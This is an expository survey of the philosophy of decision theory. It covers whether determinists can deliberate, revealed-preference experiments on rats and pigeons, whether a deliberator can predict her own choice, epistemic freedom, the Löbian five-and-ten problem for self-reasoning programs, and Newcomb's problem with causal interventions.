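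Spohn argues that neither the observer's standpoint nor the agent's is primary, although the agent's diagram may seem to be just the observer's complete one with some arrows missing. He imagines a demon that knows where every particle is and all the laws that govern them. To predict whether someone will be happy tomorrow, the demon also has to know which arrangements of particles amount to happiness, and it can't know that without the concept of happiness. Similarly, he thinks, it can't understand people who reason about what they ought to do unless it can reason that way itself. In a related way, human psychologists study mistakes in reasoning by comparing them with an ideal of good reasoning, much as physicists start from motion without friction.

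This is a good argument that nobody can fully explain human choices while ignoring standards of rationality. It is a weaker argument that acts are uncaused, even if that claim is limited to one standpoint. Leaving a cause out of a diagram isn't denying that it exists, and Spohn himself says that acts may have causes which the agent's model omits. The chooser only needs to be able to ignore the causes of her choice while she makes it, and she can do that whether or not determinism is true.

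Spohn admits that this covers only the freedom to do what one wants. People don't simply choose their desires, but they can influence them. Someone who foresees that he will acquire a taste for good wine can avoid or cultivate that taste, depending on whether he welcomes it. Economists usually recommend sophisticated choice in such cases. In what Spohn calls reflexive decision theory, the person also evaluates the preferences he foresees and may try to change them.

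### What a deliberator has to believe

Perhaps decision theory needs only a weaker kind of openness, while the person deciding needs more. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) quotes Peter van Inwagen's claim that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows that he believes he can do either. Richard Taylor made a stronger claim. As Tomis Kapitan sets it out, a deliberator must assume that what she does will be up to her, and she can't assume this if she thinks her choice will result from earlier conditions beyond her control. If Taylor is right, a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

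Caruso answers that he chose a shirt that morning by thinking about the weather and whom he might meet, while believing that earlier causes determined his choice. This is good evidence that determinists deliberate, but van Inwagen could accept that and still say that Caruso's beliefs were inconsistent. Caruso therefore adopts the philosopher Derk Pereboom's two conditions for what a rational deliberator must believe, which a determinist can meet.

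One condition is that the agent is not certain that she will take a given option, or that she won't, and does not believe that taking it would conflict with anything she treats as settled. A determinist can meet this condition because she doesn't know enough about the past and the laws of nature to work out what she will do. The other condition is that she believes deliberating makes a difference, meaning that for each option, if she judged it best, she would normally take it as a result.

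Pereboom added the condition about making a difference because of another of van Inwagen's examples. A man is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked, but doesn't know which. He can deliberate about which door to try, but it seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Yet for each door, he isn't certain that he will leave by it or certain that he won't. Determinists seem to be in his position all the time, since they believe that only one of their options is possible and don't know which.

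Pereboom answers that the man knows his deliberation might make no difference. If he judged the locked door best, he still wouldn't leave by it. By contrast, a determinist choosing among the apple, the banana and the coconut can believe of each fruit that she would take it if she judged it best. All three beliefs can be true, even though she will judge only one fruit best. David Widerker objects in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* that Pereboom still doesn't explain why deliberation is irrational in some cases and supposedly appropriate in others.

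Neil Levy's *Determinist deliberations* also discusses whether determinists can deliberate consistently. In one example, Sally knows that one of two doors is unlocked, and that the unlocked door is the one an infallible predictor has foreseen she will choose. Levy thinks she can deliberate about which door to go through, because the answer depends on the outcome of her deliberation.

In *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, Pećnjak and Anić (2026) disagree. They argue that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates, whatever they believe. They define deliberation as an active process that the agent starts, controls and ends. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature cause all of Sally's thoughts. They infer that she doesn't control her thoughts, which merely happen in her, and that she has only the illusion of deliberating. They add that Sally has no reason to think about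 the doors anyway, because she can grab either handle and the door she goes for will be the unlocked one.

But Sally can skip thinking only because she just wants to get out. Suppose one door leads to a garden and the other to a wasps' nest, and she has some clues about which is which. Now she has a good reason to think, even though the predictor is as reliable as before.

The main argument depends on the step from "something else caused her thoughts" to "she did not control them". A teacher may cause a pupil to work out a sum, but the pupil's working still produces the answer. Pećnjak and Anić could reply that the pupil isn't in control unless she could have done otherwise given exactly the same past. Determinism rules out that kind of control, but compatibilists deny that deliberation requires it, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds. Compatibilists face a harder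 test when the decision is about determinism, as in a bet on the past and the laws of nature.

### Rats on a budget

The choices in the fruit table satisfy a standard test of consistency called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. It requires that if someone chooses one thing when another is available, she never chooses the second when the first is available. Passing the test does not by itself show that she compares her options and chooses the one she prefers. In the 1970s a group of economists and psychologists began running tests of this kind on animals.

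Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that their animals consumed more of goods that became cheaper and less of goods that became dearer. In one of the group's designs, a rat could get root beer from one lever and Tom Collins mix, without the alcohol, from another. It had a limited number of lever presses, which served as its income. The researchers usually changed a price by changing the amount of liquid per press. Maloney (2004), in *Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand*, a set of lecture notes, describes the design more simply, with prices in presses per cup, and gives these figures:

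| Trial | Presses allowed | Price of root beer | Price of Collins mix | Cups of root beer | Cups of Collins mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In trial 2, each cup of root beer takes fewer presses than before, but the rat also has fewer presses to spend. It has just enough to buy four cups of each drink again, but it buys five of root beer and three of Collins mix. This is consistent with trial 1, where the new combination would have taken 5 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 65 presses and the rat had only 60. If it had switched to three cups of root beer and five of Collins mix, it would have broken the weak axiom, because that combination would have taken only 55 presses in trial 1 and the rat chose four of each instead.

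Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, describe a similar test on four pigeons that worked for food. They halved the amount of food each bird earned for a given amount of work and gave it half its usual food for free, so it could still get the same total for the same work. All four birds made choices that the axiom allows. In further tests the pattern held except when work earned food at the highest rate, where the birds' behaviour became unstable or their preferences changed.

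Other results fit the theory less well. In one experiment the researchers changed the price of a rat's root beer and later changed it back. The rat's consumption did not fully return to what it had been, and the difference was statistically significant (t = 3.13, with 18 degrees of freedom). The rat had made different choices from the same menu, so a single table like the one for the fruits could not describe its behaviour. When the goods were food and water and prices changed sharply, hungry and thirsty rats left part of their budget unspent and lost a lot of weight. According to Kagel and Battalio, nothing in economic theory would have led anyone to expect this.

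Even perfect consistency would not show that an animal was comparing its options. A machine could press the two levers in turn until its presses ran out. In trial 1 it would spend 30 presses on each drink and get three cups of root beer and six of Collins mix. In trial 2 it would get four of each. A consumer would make the same choices if its utility were the number of cups of root beer multiplied by the number of cups of Collins mix. In trial 1, for instance, 3 × 6 = 18 is better than 4 × 4 = 16 or 2 × 8 = 16. Leaving aside half-filled cups, the machine would pass the test at any prices, even though prices have no effect on which lever it presses.

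Kagel and Battalio don't claim their animals calculate. They quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who pointed out that physicists can describe a particle's path as maximizing some quantity even though the particle is "obviously not acting consciously or purposively". They also say they knew of no attempt to distinguish animals that really calculate from animals that only behave as if they did.

The order of an animal's choices can reveal more than the totals. van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015), in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, gave eight rats a daily budget of nosepokes to spend on chocolate and vanilla soymilk. When prices changed, the researchers sometimes adjusted the budget to compensate. The rats responded differently to the new prices with and without this compensation, and the difference appeared early in the session, long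 before the budget ran out. This suggests that the size of the budget affected how much the rats valued each drink, an effect that the machine that alternates between levers would not show.

These experiments also bear on List's claim that choice data lose their usual meaning unless the options are really open. Each session with the soymilk began with eight trials, four for each side, that gave the rat no choice of drink but taught it what each side offered. The researchers had to make sure that a rat would get chocolate if it chose one side and vanilla if it chose the other, and they could see that its choices changed with the prices. They did not have to find out whether the rat's past and the laws of nature left it more than one possible future.

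## A bet on one's own choice: whether a deliberator can predict what she will do

Some philosophers deny that a person can give odds on a choice she is making now. They think that while she is deciding between two options, she has no credence in taking either of them. Isaac Levi's slogan for this thesis is that deliberation crowds out prediction. People can still give odds on what a friend will order for dinner, or on what they will order themselves next Tuesday.

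Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak version, someone who is choosing can't have a credence of 0 or 1 in any of her options. This is close to Pereboom's condition that a rational deliberator must not be certain which option she will take. Under the strong version, she has no credences at all about which option she will take, so she can't even think it 70% likely that she will order the fish. Levi and Spohn both defend the strong version.

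If a deliberator has no credences about what she will choose, Savage's theory can stay as it is, because it assigns credences only to states. Jeffrey's theory has a problem, because it calculates Cr(S | A) by dividing by the agent's credence in A. Rabinowicz thinks evidential decision theorists could solve this by treating conditional credences as basic. A woman could then be fairly sure that she will get wet if she goes for a walk, without having any credence that she will go.

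### A bet on the cinema

Suppose a walk this afternoon has a utility of 10 for a deliberator, and going to the cinema has a utility of 8. Someone offers her a bet that she will go to the cinema. The bet costs c and pays g if she goes, with both amounts measured in the same units of utility.

| | She walks | She goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses the bet | 10 | 8 |
| She takes the bet | 10 − c | 8 + g − c |

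As long as the bet costs something, taking it and then walking is worse than just walking. So she compares 10 with 8 + g − c, and if g − c is more than 2, she takes the bet and goes to the cinema.

Bets normally reveal credences because the odds matter. If her credence in rain is 0.7, she will pay up to 7 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and up to 70 for one that pays 100. Her highest price is 0.7 of the prize both times. Her bets on the cinema have no such constant ratio. She will pay 6 for a bet that pays 9, because she gains 3, but she won't pay 2 for a bet that pays 3, although the ratio of price to prize is the same. She will also pay 97 for a bet that pays 100, which would normally mean that she was almost sure of winning before anyone made the offer.

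Spohn argued in 1977 that if having a credence means being ready to bet at certain odds, a person deciding whether to go to the cinema has no credence that she will go.

Rabinowicz objects that taking the bet is not the same as deciding to go. If she suspects that she might take the bet and then go for a walk anyway, she may sensibly refuse it even when g − c is more than 2. Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will do whatever is best for her. But then she could work out which option she will take and be certain of it, which the weak thesis rules out.

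The argument doesn't need this certainty, because an offer that only makes her more likely to go still changes the credence it was supposed to measure. But the same is true of a bet on what she will do next week, and Levi, at least, accepts that people can have credences about their future choices. One could measure those credences with bets that she would forget as soon as she made them, so that they gave her no new reason to act. This doesn't work for a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget the bet.

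Rabinowicz concludes that credences are not always readiness to bet. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he can imagine the prize keeping him awake. He clearly has a credence that he will fall asleep, even though a bet can't measure it accurately because offering the bet would change it.

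Rabinowicz even describes an arrangement that could reveal an act-credence in principle. The woman agrees to a price c for a bet that pays 10 if she goes to the cinema, without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If her credence in going is 0.3, the bet is worth 3 to her, so she expects to gain 3 − c by buying and c − 3 by selling. One of these is a loss unless c is 3. So if she has no idea which side she will get, and guards against the worse one, 3 is the only price she will accept. He admits this is hardly practical, because as soon as she suspects she will be the buyer, she has a new reason to go to the cinema.

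### Levi's argument and his answer to Rabinowicz

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option a deliberator prefers. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she walks. She can take the bet and walk, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10. If her credence is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, it is 10/10 = 1, and she is certain that she will walk. By the weak thesis, the cinema is then no longer one of her options.

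In every choice, anyone whose act-credences guided her bets would be certain of taking one of her best options, so those would be the only options she had. The rule of maximizing expected utility would then never exclude an option. Levi grants that this is not a contradiction, but he rejects act-credences because he thinks such a rule is meant to narrow down a set of options. List has a similar worry about determinism.

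Rabinowicz replies that being willing to bet *and* walk is not the same as being willing to bet. He gives the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate. If the motorist has any doubt about whether he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, if the woman has any doubt about whether she will walk, she should not pay 10 for a bet that can pay at most 10. Her credence depends on what she would pay for the bet on its own.

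Levi answers that a deliberator can't consider the bet on its own. When someone offers her the bet, she has four options, one of which is to take the bet and walk. If that is really an option, she must be certain that she would walk if she chose it. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to treat the walk as something that might or might not happen, and she would then be predicting what she will do instead of deciding.

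Given this answer, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. If taking the bet and walking is a single option, the price she would pay reflects what she can bring about, not how confident she was before the offer that she would walk. Rabinowicz also thinks that ordinary bets fail to measure act-credences. They disagree about whether a credence that can't guide her bets is worth having. Levi says that a deliberator could coherently have such credences, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

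Hájek finds two other gaps in Levi's argument. Someone can be certain that she will choose rationally and still not know what she will choose, because she hasn't yet worked out which option is best. If she could see the answer at once, she wouldn't need to deliberate. And even if she is certain that she will choose the red wine, she can still choose the white. Levi counts an option as unavailable if she is certain that she won't take it, so his sense of "can" is much narrower than Schwarz's.

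### Whether act-credences have any use

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't mention bets. To rank the walk and the cinema, the woman needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like it. The walk gets 10 and the cinema 8 however likely she is to go to the cinema. Neither her ranking nor her choice would reveal her act-credences, so Spohn sees no reason to include them in a model of her decision.

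He is right that her act-credences don't affect this ranking, but it doesn't follow that she lacks them. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. Savage's theory makes no use of how much people like different states, yet the woman can still prefer sunshine to rain.

It would also be strange for her act-credences to disappear. Suppose that at noon she thinks she will probably go for a walk, because she has done so on most of her free afternoons. At two o'clock she starts deliberating. Rabinowicz asks why she should then give up her earlier estimate, since starting to deliberate is not evidence against it. The estimate may even help her spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) adds that people can use such estimates to make other plans before they have decided. Someone who thinks she will probably accept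 a job abroad might start looking at rents there.

If she had to give up her act-credences, she would have to give up many other credences too. Suppose she thinks she has a 0.8 chance of meeting a friend if she goes to the cinema and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. If her overall credence in meeting the friend is 0.5, the probability calculus fixes her credence in going to the cinema:

Cr(cinema) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

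To avoid this act-credence, she must have no credence in meeting her friend. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. Hájek finds it hard to believe and points out that it can also cause trouble for causal decision theory. If Lewis's dependency hypotheses are correlated with what she will do, she can't have credences in them either, and the causal formula gives her no answer.

Hájek also thinks that people obviously make such comparisons while they are choosing. A diner still thinking about the wine can judge that she is more likely to have the red than the red followed by port, and that she is more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Some theories rely even more on act-credences, treating deliberation as revising them until they settle.

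### Beliefs that are part of deciding

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that beliefs about one's own acts are part of exercising control over them. The woman can't see herself as entirely free to walk or not unless she believes that deciding to walk would cause her to walk. She also can't reach a deliberate decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. In Joyce's model, her confidence that she is deciding to walk rises as the walk seems better than the cinema and falls as it seems worse. Once she is certain, she has usually made her decision.

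Joyce agrees with Spohn that a deliberator's beliefs about what she will do don't justify her choice. "I will probably go for a walk, so I should" is bad reasoning. He thinks these beliefs instead help explain how her beliefs and desires cause her to act. He also holds that she may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, because her belief about her decision will provide its own evidence.

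Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. If a credence is a readiness to bet, as it was for Ramsey, a deliberator can't have credences about her present options. But we can easily define "credence" so that she can. Suppose she carries a phone that constantly predicts what she will do, and we count its predictions as hers whenever she has none of her own. She then has credences about her options by definition. Less trivially, Joyce counts an intention that is still taking shape as a partial belief. Ramsey would not call it a belief, because beliefs have to respond to evidence, but he wouldn't deny that she has the intention.

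"Deliberation" can also refer to a whole afternoon of wondering whether to go out, or only to the moments when the deliberator revises her intention. Someone who denies that she can predict her choice at those moments may still accept that she can estimate, between them, which way she is leaning.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply to Hájek's complaint that credences shouldn't vanish and reappear. They imagine a detective who is 75% confident at noon that the butler did it. She discovers important evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon pacing the garden. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet arrived at a new figure. We can say either that she has no credence for now or that her old one is under review, and little seems to depend on which we choose.

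But the detective is still trying to follow the evidence, while a deliberator settles the question by deciding. Liu and Price explain the difference using the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. When a woman is asked whether she believes it is raining, she normally considers the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, when she is asked what she is going to do, she considers what would be best to do. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he *expects* to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question seems only to repeat the first.

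This explains why deliberators don't usually consult their own track records, but it is less clear that they can't. A guest who has ordered toast every day for a week, each time after resolving to give it up, could honestly say before making up his mind that he will probably order it again. Liu and Price could reply that he briefly stops deliberating to make the prediction. But if people can switch between deliberating and predicting that easily, it hardly matters to decision theory whether they can do both at once.

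### When success is up to oneself

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that Hájek's examples are too easy, because nobody worries about whether she will manage to drink the wine she has chosen. Vavova takes another example from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman who has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise is wondering whether to train for a marathon. Believing she will succeed goes against the evidence, but if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

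Vavova compares her with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of getting into the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the runner can't decide to win the lottery, whereas the first woman can decide to keep training. If the first woman treats her record like lottery odds, she mistakenly regards something that is up to her as if it were not.

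Even so, Vavova doesn't want her to ignore her record. Someone who has smoked for years should know how often people fail to quit, because she can then arrange support and avoid trying at a stressful time. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't crowd it out. Perhaps the woman with the poor record should be somewhat more confident than 30%, or should hold that estimate less firmly than she would the odds in a lottery.

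The suggestion that she should be more confident is hard to defend. Her past resolutions were also up to her, and she broke 70% of them, so the 30% already reflects how often she succeeds when success is up to her. Her case also differs from the choice between the walk and the cinema, because most of what she is predicting is months away. Levi would let her predict her later decisions about training, so the dispute between actualists and possibilists applies to her as it does to Professor Procrastinate.

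### Epistemic freedom

Joyce's idea that a belief about one's decision can make itself true comes from David Velleman, who called the result *epistemic freedom*. Fernandes explains it with the example of Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin is torn between the two options and comes to believe that she will take one of them, this desire is enough to make her take it. She will be right whichever she believes, so Velleman thinks she is entitled to believe either, regardless of the evidence.

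Velleman holds that Tamsin's decision is itself a belief of this kind. He thinks this also explains why people feel free when they deliberate. They are licensed to believe that they will do any one of several things, and they mistake this licence for a real possibility of doing any of them. In the version that Joyce and Jenann Ismael defend, Tamsin's belief is about her decision, not her act. Believing that she is deciding to go to bed makes it true that she is, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

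Huw Price treats these accounts as different ways of expressing the idea behind Levi's thesis. If a deliberator can always prove a prediction about her own choice wrong, the prediction carries no authority for her. Fernandes replies that the accounts explain the feeling of freedom in incompatible ways. On an account like Levi's, Tamsin seems free partly because she doesn't know what she will do, whereas on Velleman's she would seem free even if she had conclusive evidence of what she will do. So if a reliable friend convinces her that she will go to bed, Velleman's account implies that she can keep deliberating, and Levi's implies that she can't.

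Fernandes mainly wants to know whether epistemic freedom explains the feeling of being free, but her examples also help to show whether it amounts to control. Suppose Tamsin is reading at night and her partner tells her she will go to bed. She trusts him, so she believes it, and because she believes it, she goes. She had epistemic freedom, since she would also have been right if she had believed she would stay up. But she went to bed because of his prediction, without comparing sleep with another chapter. She may still have had deliberative control, if she would have stopped to think had the book been too good to put down, but that control didn't come from her epistemic freedom.

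Tamsin's son Carlo has a similar power over his Christmas presents. His mother finds out what he believes Santa will bring and buys it. Fernandes argues that this doesn't entitle him to believe that he will get a toy bear. Once he believes it, he will have good evidence that it is true, but he has none beforehand. That remains so even if he discovers what his mother is doing.

Her most telling example is Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he was going to swim in a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. He also knows that he is too terrified of crocodiles to form that belief. By Velleman's definition he has epistemic freedom about swimming, but he can't decide to swim. To exclude him, the definition must also require that the agent can form whichever belief she likes. But most people can't form beliefs at will, just as the woman in the toxin puzzle couldn't form her intention.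 If decisions are beliefs, the power to form either belief at will is the power to decide either way, which is the control that epistemic freedom was supposed to explain.

Fernandes prefers accounts based on ignorance, which avoid these problems. Ignorance doesn't amount to control either, since people don't know how a tossed coin will land but can't control it. At most, not knowing what they will do leaves room for people to settle it by deliberating.

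### Five dollars or ten

The worry so far has been that a person who can predict her choice is no longer really choosing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes a program that still chooses, but chooses badly because it can reason about itself. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only money matters. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays $5 if it takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10.

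Before acting, the program spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the $10 bill really is worth more. But consider the following statement, P:

*If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

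Given enough time to search, the program will take the $5. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will eventually find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and it is false that the program takes the $10.
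4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, any P for which one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" is itself provable.
6. So P is provable. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a particular statement S only if it can also prove S. The theorem is surprising because it seems harmless to assume that whatever is provable is true.

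The program makes no logical error. P is true, but only because the program takes the $5. For the same reason, it is true that if the program takes the $10, it gets a million dollars. Its mistake is to use such a statement to judge what *would* happen if it took the $10, which is what the conditionals in Stalnaker's version of causal decision theory are about. More search time doesn't help, because the program needs a long search to find the misleading proof.

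An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem if it is certain that it will take the $5. Its credence in taking the $10 is then 0, so its credence in getting $10, given that it takes the $10, is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This seems to support the weak thesis, at least for agents that use Jeffrey's definition of conditional credence.

A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that is nearly certain it will take the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and likely to do other terrible things. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, and goes left. If it goes left only because of this reasoning, it may be avoiding a perfectly good path.

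One remedy is to program the machine to do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. It then can't predict its own choice, and over many similar choices it can learn what each option is really like. This in effect makes the crowding-out thesis true of the machine. But acting unpredictably can have different results from acting normally. A security guard might get away with an unforeseeable theft, but an employer who judges character well won't hire someone who routinely steals.

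People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who has to choose between $5 and $10 knows that she will take the $10. When she imagines taking the $5, she may have odd thoughts, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less money, and takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something they don't yet understand.

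Part of the explanation may be that people don't meet the conditions of Löb's theorem. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents who can reason about themselves in this way. These logics are highly idealized, for example in assuming that an agent knows or believes everything the logic can prove. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency and are meant to be closer to human knowledge and belief.

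The woman and the program also reason in different orders. She sees that the $10 is worth more, which she can do without knowing anything about herself, and predicts from this that she will take it. The program ranks the bills using a statement that is true only because of what it will do. So the five-and-ten problem doesn't show that people can't predict their choices. If anything, the woman's case counts against even the weak thesis, since she is certain what she will choose and chooses well. Levi could reply, though, that such an easy choice leaves her nothing to deliberate about.

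People may still make something like the machine's mistake about the right-hand path. A man who never speaks in meetings might think that he would speak only if he were very upset, and that he would then embarrass himself. If he stays silent for that reason, he is judging speaking by what would have to go wrong for him to do it, and he will never find out that he could have spoken calmly.

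## Newcomb's problem: a choice as evidence and as an intervention

The man who stays silent in meetings seems to be making a mistake when he judges speaking by what it would be a sign of. But in Newcomb's problem, someone who judges her options this way will probably leave with a million dollars, and someone who doesn't, with a thousand. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

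A woman stands before two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take just the opaque box or both. Yesterday a predictor forecast what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right about 99% of the people who take only the opaque box and 99% of those who take both, and she knows all this.

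| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she weights each result by her credence in the prediction given her choice:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

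So she should take one box. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance, because taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), there are two dependency hypotheses to consider: the million is there whatever she does, or it is missing whatever she does. If q is her credence that it is there, the calculation is:

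One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is, even if the predictor is perfect. In that case she would get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, but if she got the million, she could still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic case with the same structure. Two people who think exactly alike must each decide, without any contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But if one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other is cooperating too.

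People who take one box point out that they usually end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that being poorer is not their fault, because the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also accept that anyone who expects to meet the predictor should try to become the kind of person who takes one box, while still holding that it is irrational to take only one.

### News and results

Jeffrey's theory treats "I take one box" as a proposition about the world, like "it rains", and evaluates it by its news value. The woman would be delighted to learn that it was true, because she could infer what the predictor probably did yesterday. CDT treats her choice as something she brings about while everything she can't affect stays as it is. Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's "value", which measures how good it is as news, from its "utility", which measures how well it achieves the agent's goals.

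Medical examples make it attractive to view a choice as an intervention. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Taking up smoking would be bad news for someone who enjoys it, because it would suggest that she has the gene. But it seems pointless for her to abstain, since that wouldn't change whether she has it.

### Deleting the arrows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed a precise way to represent the difference between observing something and bringing it about. A falling barometer reading is evidence of a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone pushes the needle down, its position no longer depends on the air pressure and is no longer evidence of a storm. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a diagram with arrows from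 causes to effects, this is represented by deleting the arrow from the air pressure to the needle and keeping the other arrows.

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose that half of all people are one-boxers and half are two-boxers, that everyone chooses according to type, and that the predictor identifies a person's type correctly 99% of the time. The arrows are:

Type → Prediction → Money

Type → Choice → Money

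The probability of any combination of type, prediction and choice is a product of three factors:

P(type) × P(prediction | type) × P(choice | type)

If an observer sees the woman take one box, he learns that she is a one-boxer, so the probability of the million is 0.99. But if she intervenes on her choice, this removes the arrow from type to choice, along with the last factor. Taking one box is then no evidence about her type, and the probability of the million is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as if she takes both boxes. Taking one box is therefore worth $500,000, and taking both is worth $501,000.

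In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used this machinery to argue that much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is misplaced. They thought both sides could use the evidential formula and differ only over what to put in it. One side calculates the value of taking one box given the event that the agent takes it, and the other calculates it given an action that brings about that event. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, they traced the dispute to whether making a decision is an intervention, which is a question about what happens when people make decisions rather than about how to choose. Causal decision theorists think a decision is an intervention, and evidential decision theorists disagree.

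Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reaches the same diagram without deleting any arrows. He starts from his ban on credences about one's present options. In these diagrams, an arrow into a variable requires probabilities for that variable given its causes. The arrow from type to choice, for example, requires P(choice | type). If the woman's model contains no probabilities for her own choice, it can't contain any arrows into that choice.

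But the ban alone does not lead to taking two boxes. She could think that the million is 99% likely given that she takes one box, without having a credence about whether she will. If her choice has no causes in the model, this connection has to appear as an arrow from her choice to the prediction. To get the causal answer, Spohn also has to exclude that arrow, on the ground that her choice can't affect what happened yesterday.

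### Whether choosing is intervening

Someone can push a barometer needle from outside the barometer, but the woman can't make her choice from outside her own character. The predictor succeeds because her choice has causes that he can detect. If she thinks she is cutting her choice off from those causes, she has to think that he can't predict it, which goes against his record. Stern agrees in *The Chances of Choices* that she has no reason to regard herself as an exception.

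Stern suggests that those who take both boxes could reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The woman should then be confident that she is not making a genuine choice, but she should ignore this and choose as if she were intervening. This reply preserves the recommendation to take both boxes, but it no longer describes what she thinks she is doing, and it is unclear why she should follow advice meant for a situation she is confident she isn't in.

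Schwarz objects that an agent may have a real choice even if she can't "intervene" in the technical sense used here. A robot's choices may depend entirely on earlier causes, but robots "still face decisions", and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots. A theory that applied only to agents whose choices didn't depend entirely on earlier causes would be useless for this purpose.

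Fernandes raises a more general objection in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*. Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward define interventions carefully, but they never show that human decisions meet the definition "except by stipulation". Woodward says that causal relations matter because people can use them to control things, but he also explains control in terms of interventions. So we can't use causal diagrams to determine whether a decision is an intervention, because whoever draws them has to settle this first.

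CDT doesn't need the claim that choices are interventions. Lewis's formula uses the woman's credences about what depends on her choice, and contains nothing about what causes that choice. She can believe that her character will cause her to take one box and still ask how much she would get if she took both. Deleting the arrow is then a way to work out the answer, and doesn't describe how she chooses. But this undoes Glymour and Meek's reconciliation, because the two sides could agree about all the causes of her choice and still disagree about how to evaluate it.

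Their argument has another gap, which Stern illustrates with a case about two weather forecasters. A woman in New Orleans is certain that rain there and bad air in Shanghai are causally unconnected. One forecaster gives each event a 0.8 chance, and the other gives each a 0.4 chance. She thinks the forecasters are equally likely to be right, so her credence in bad air is 0.6. Then she sees rain outside her window. This makes the first forecaster twice as credible as the second, and her credence in bad air rises to about 0.67. Similarly, even a genuine intervention could be evidence about things it doesn't affect, if the agent was unsure how likely she was to make it.

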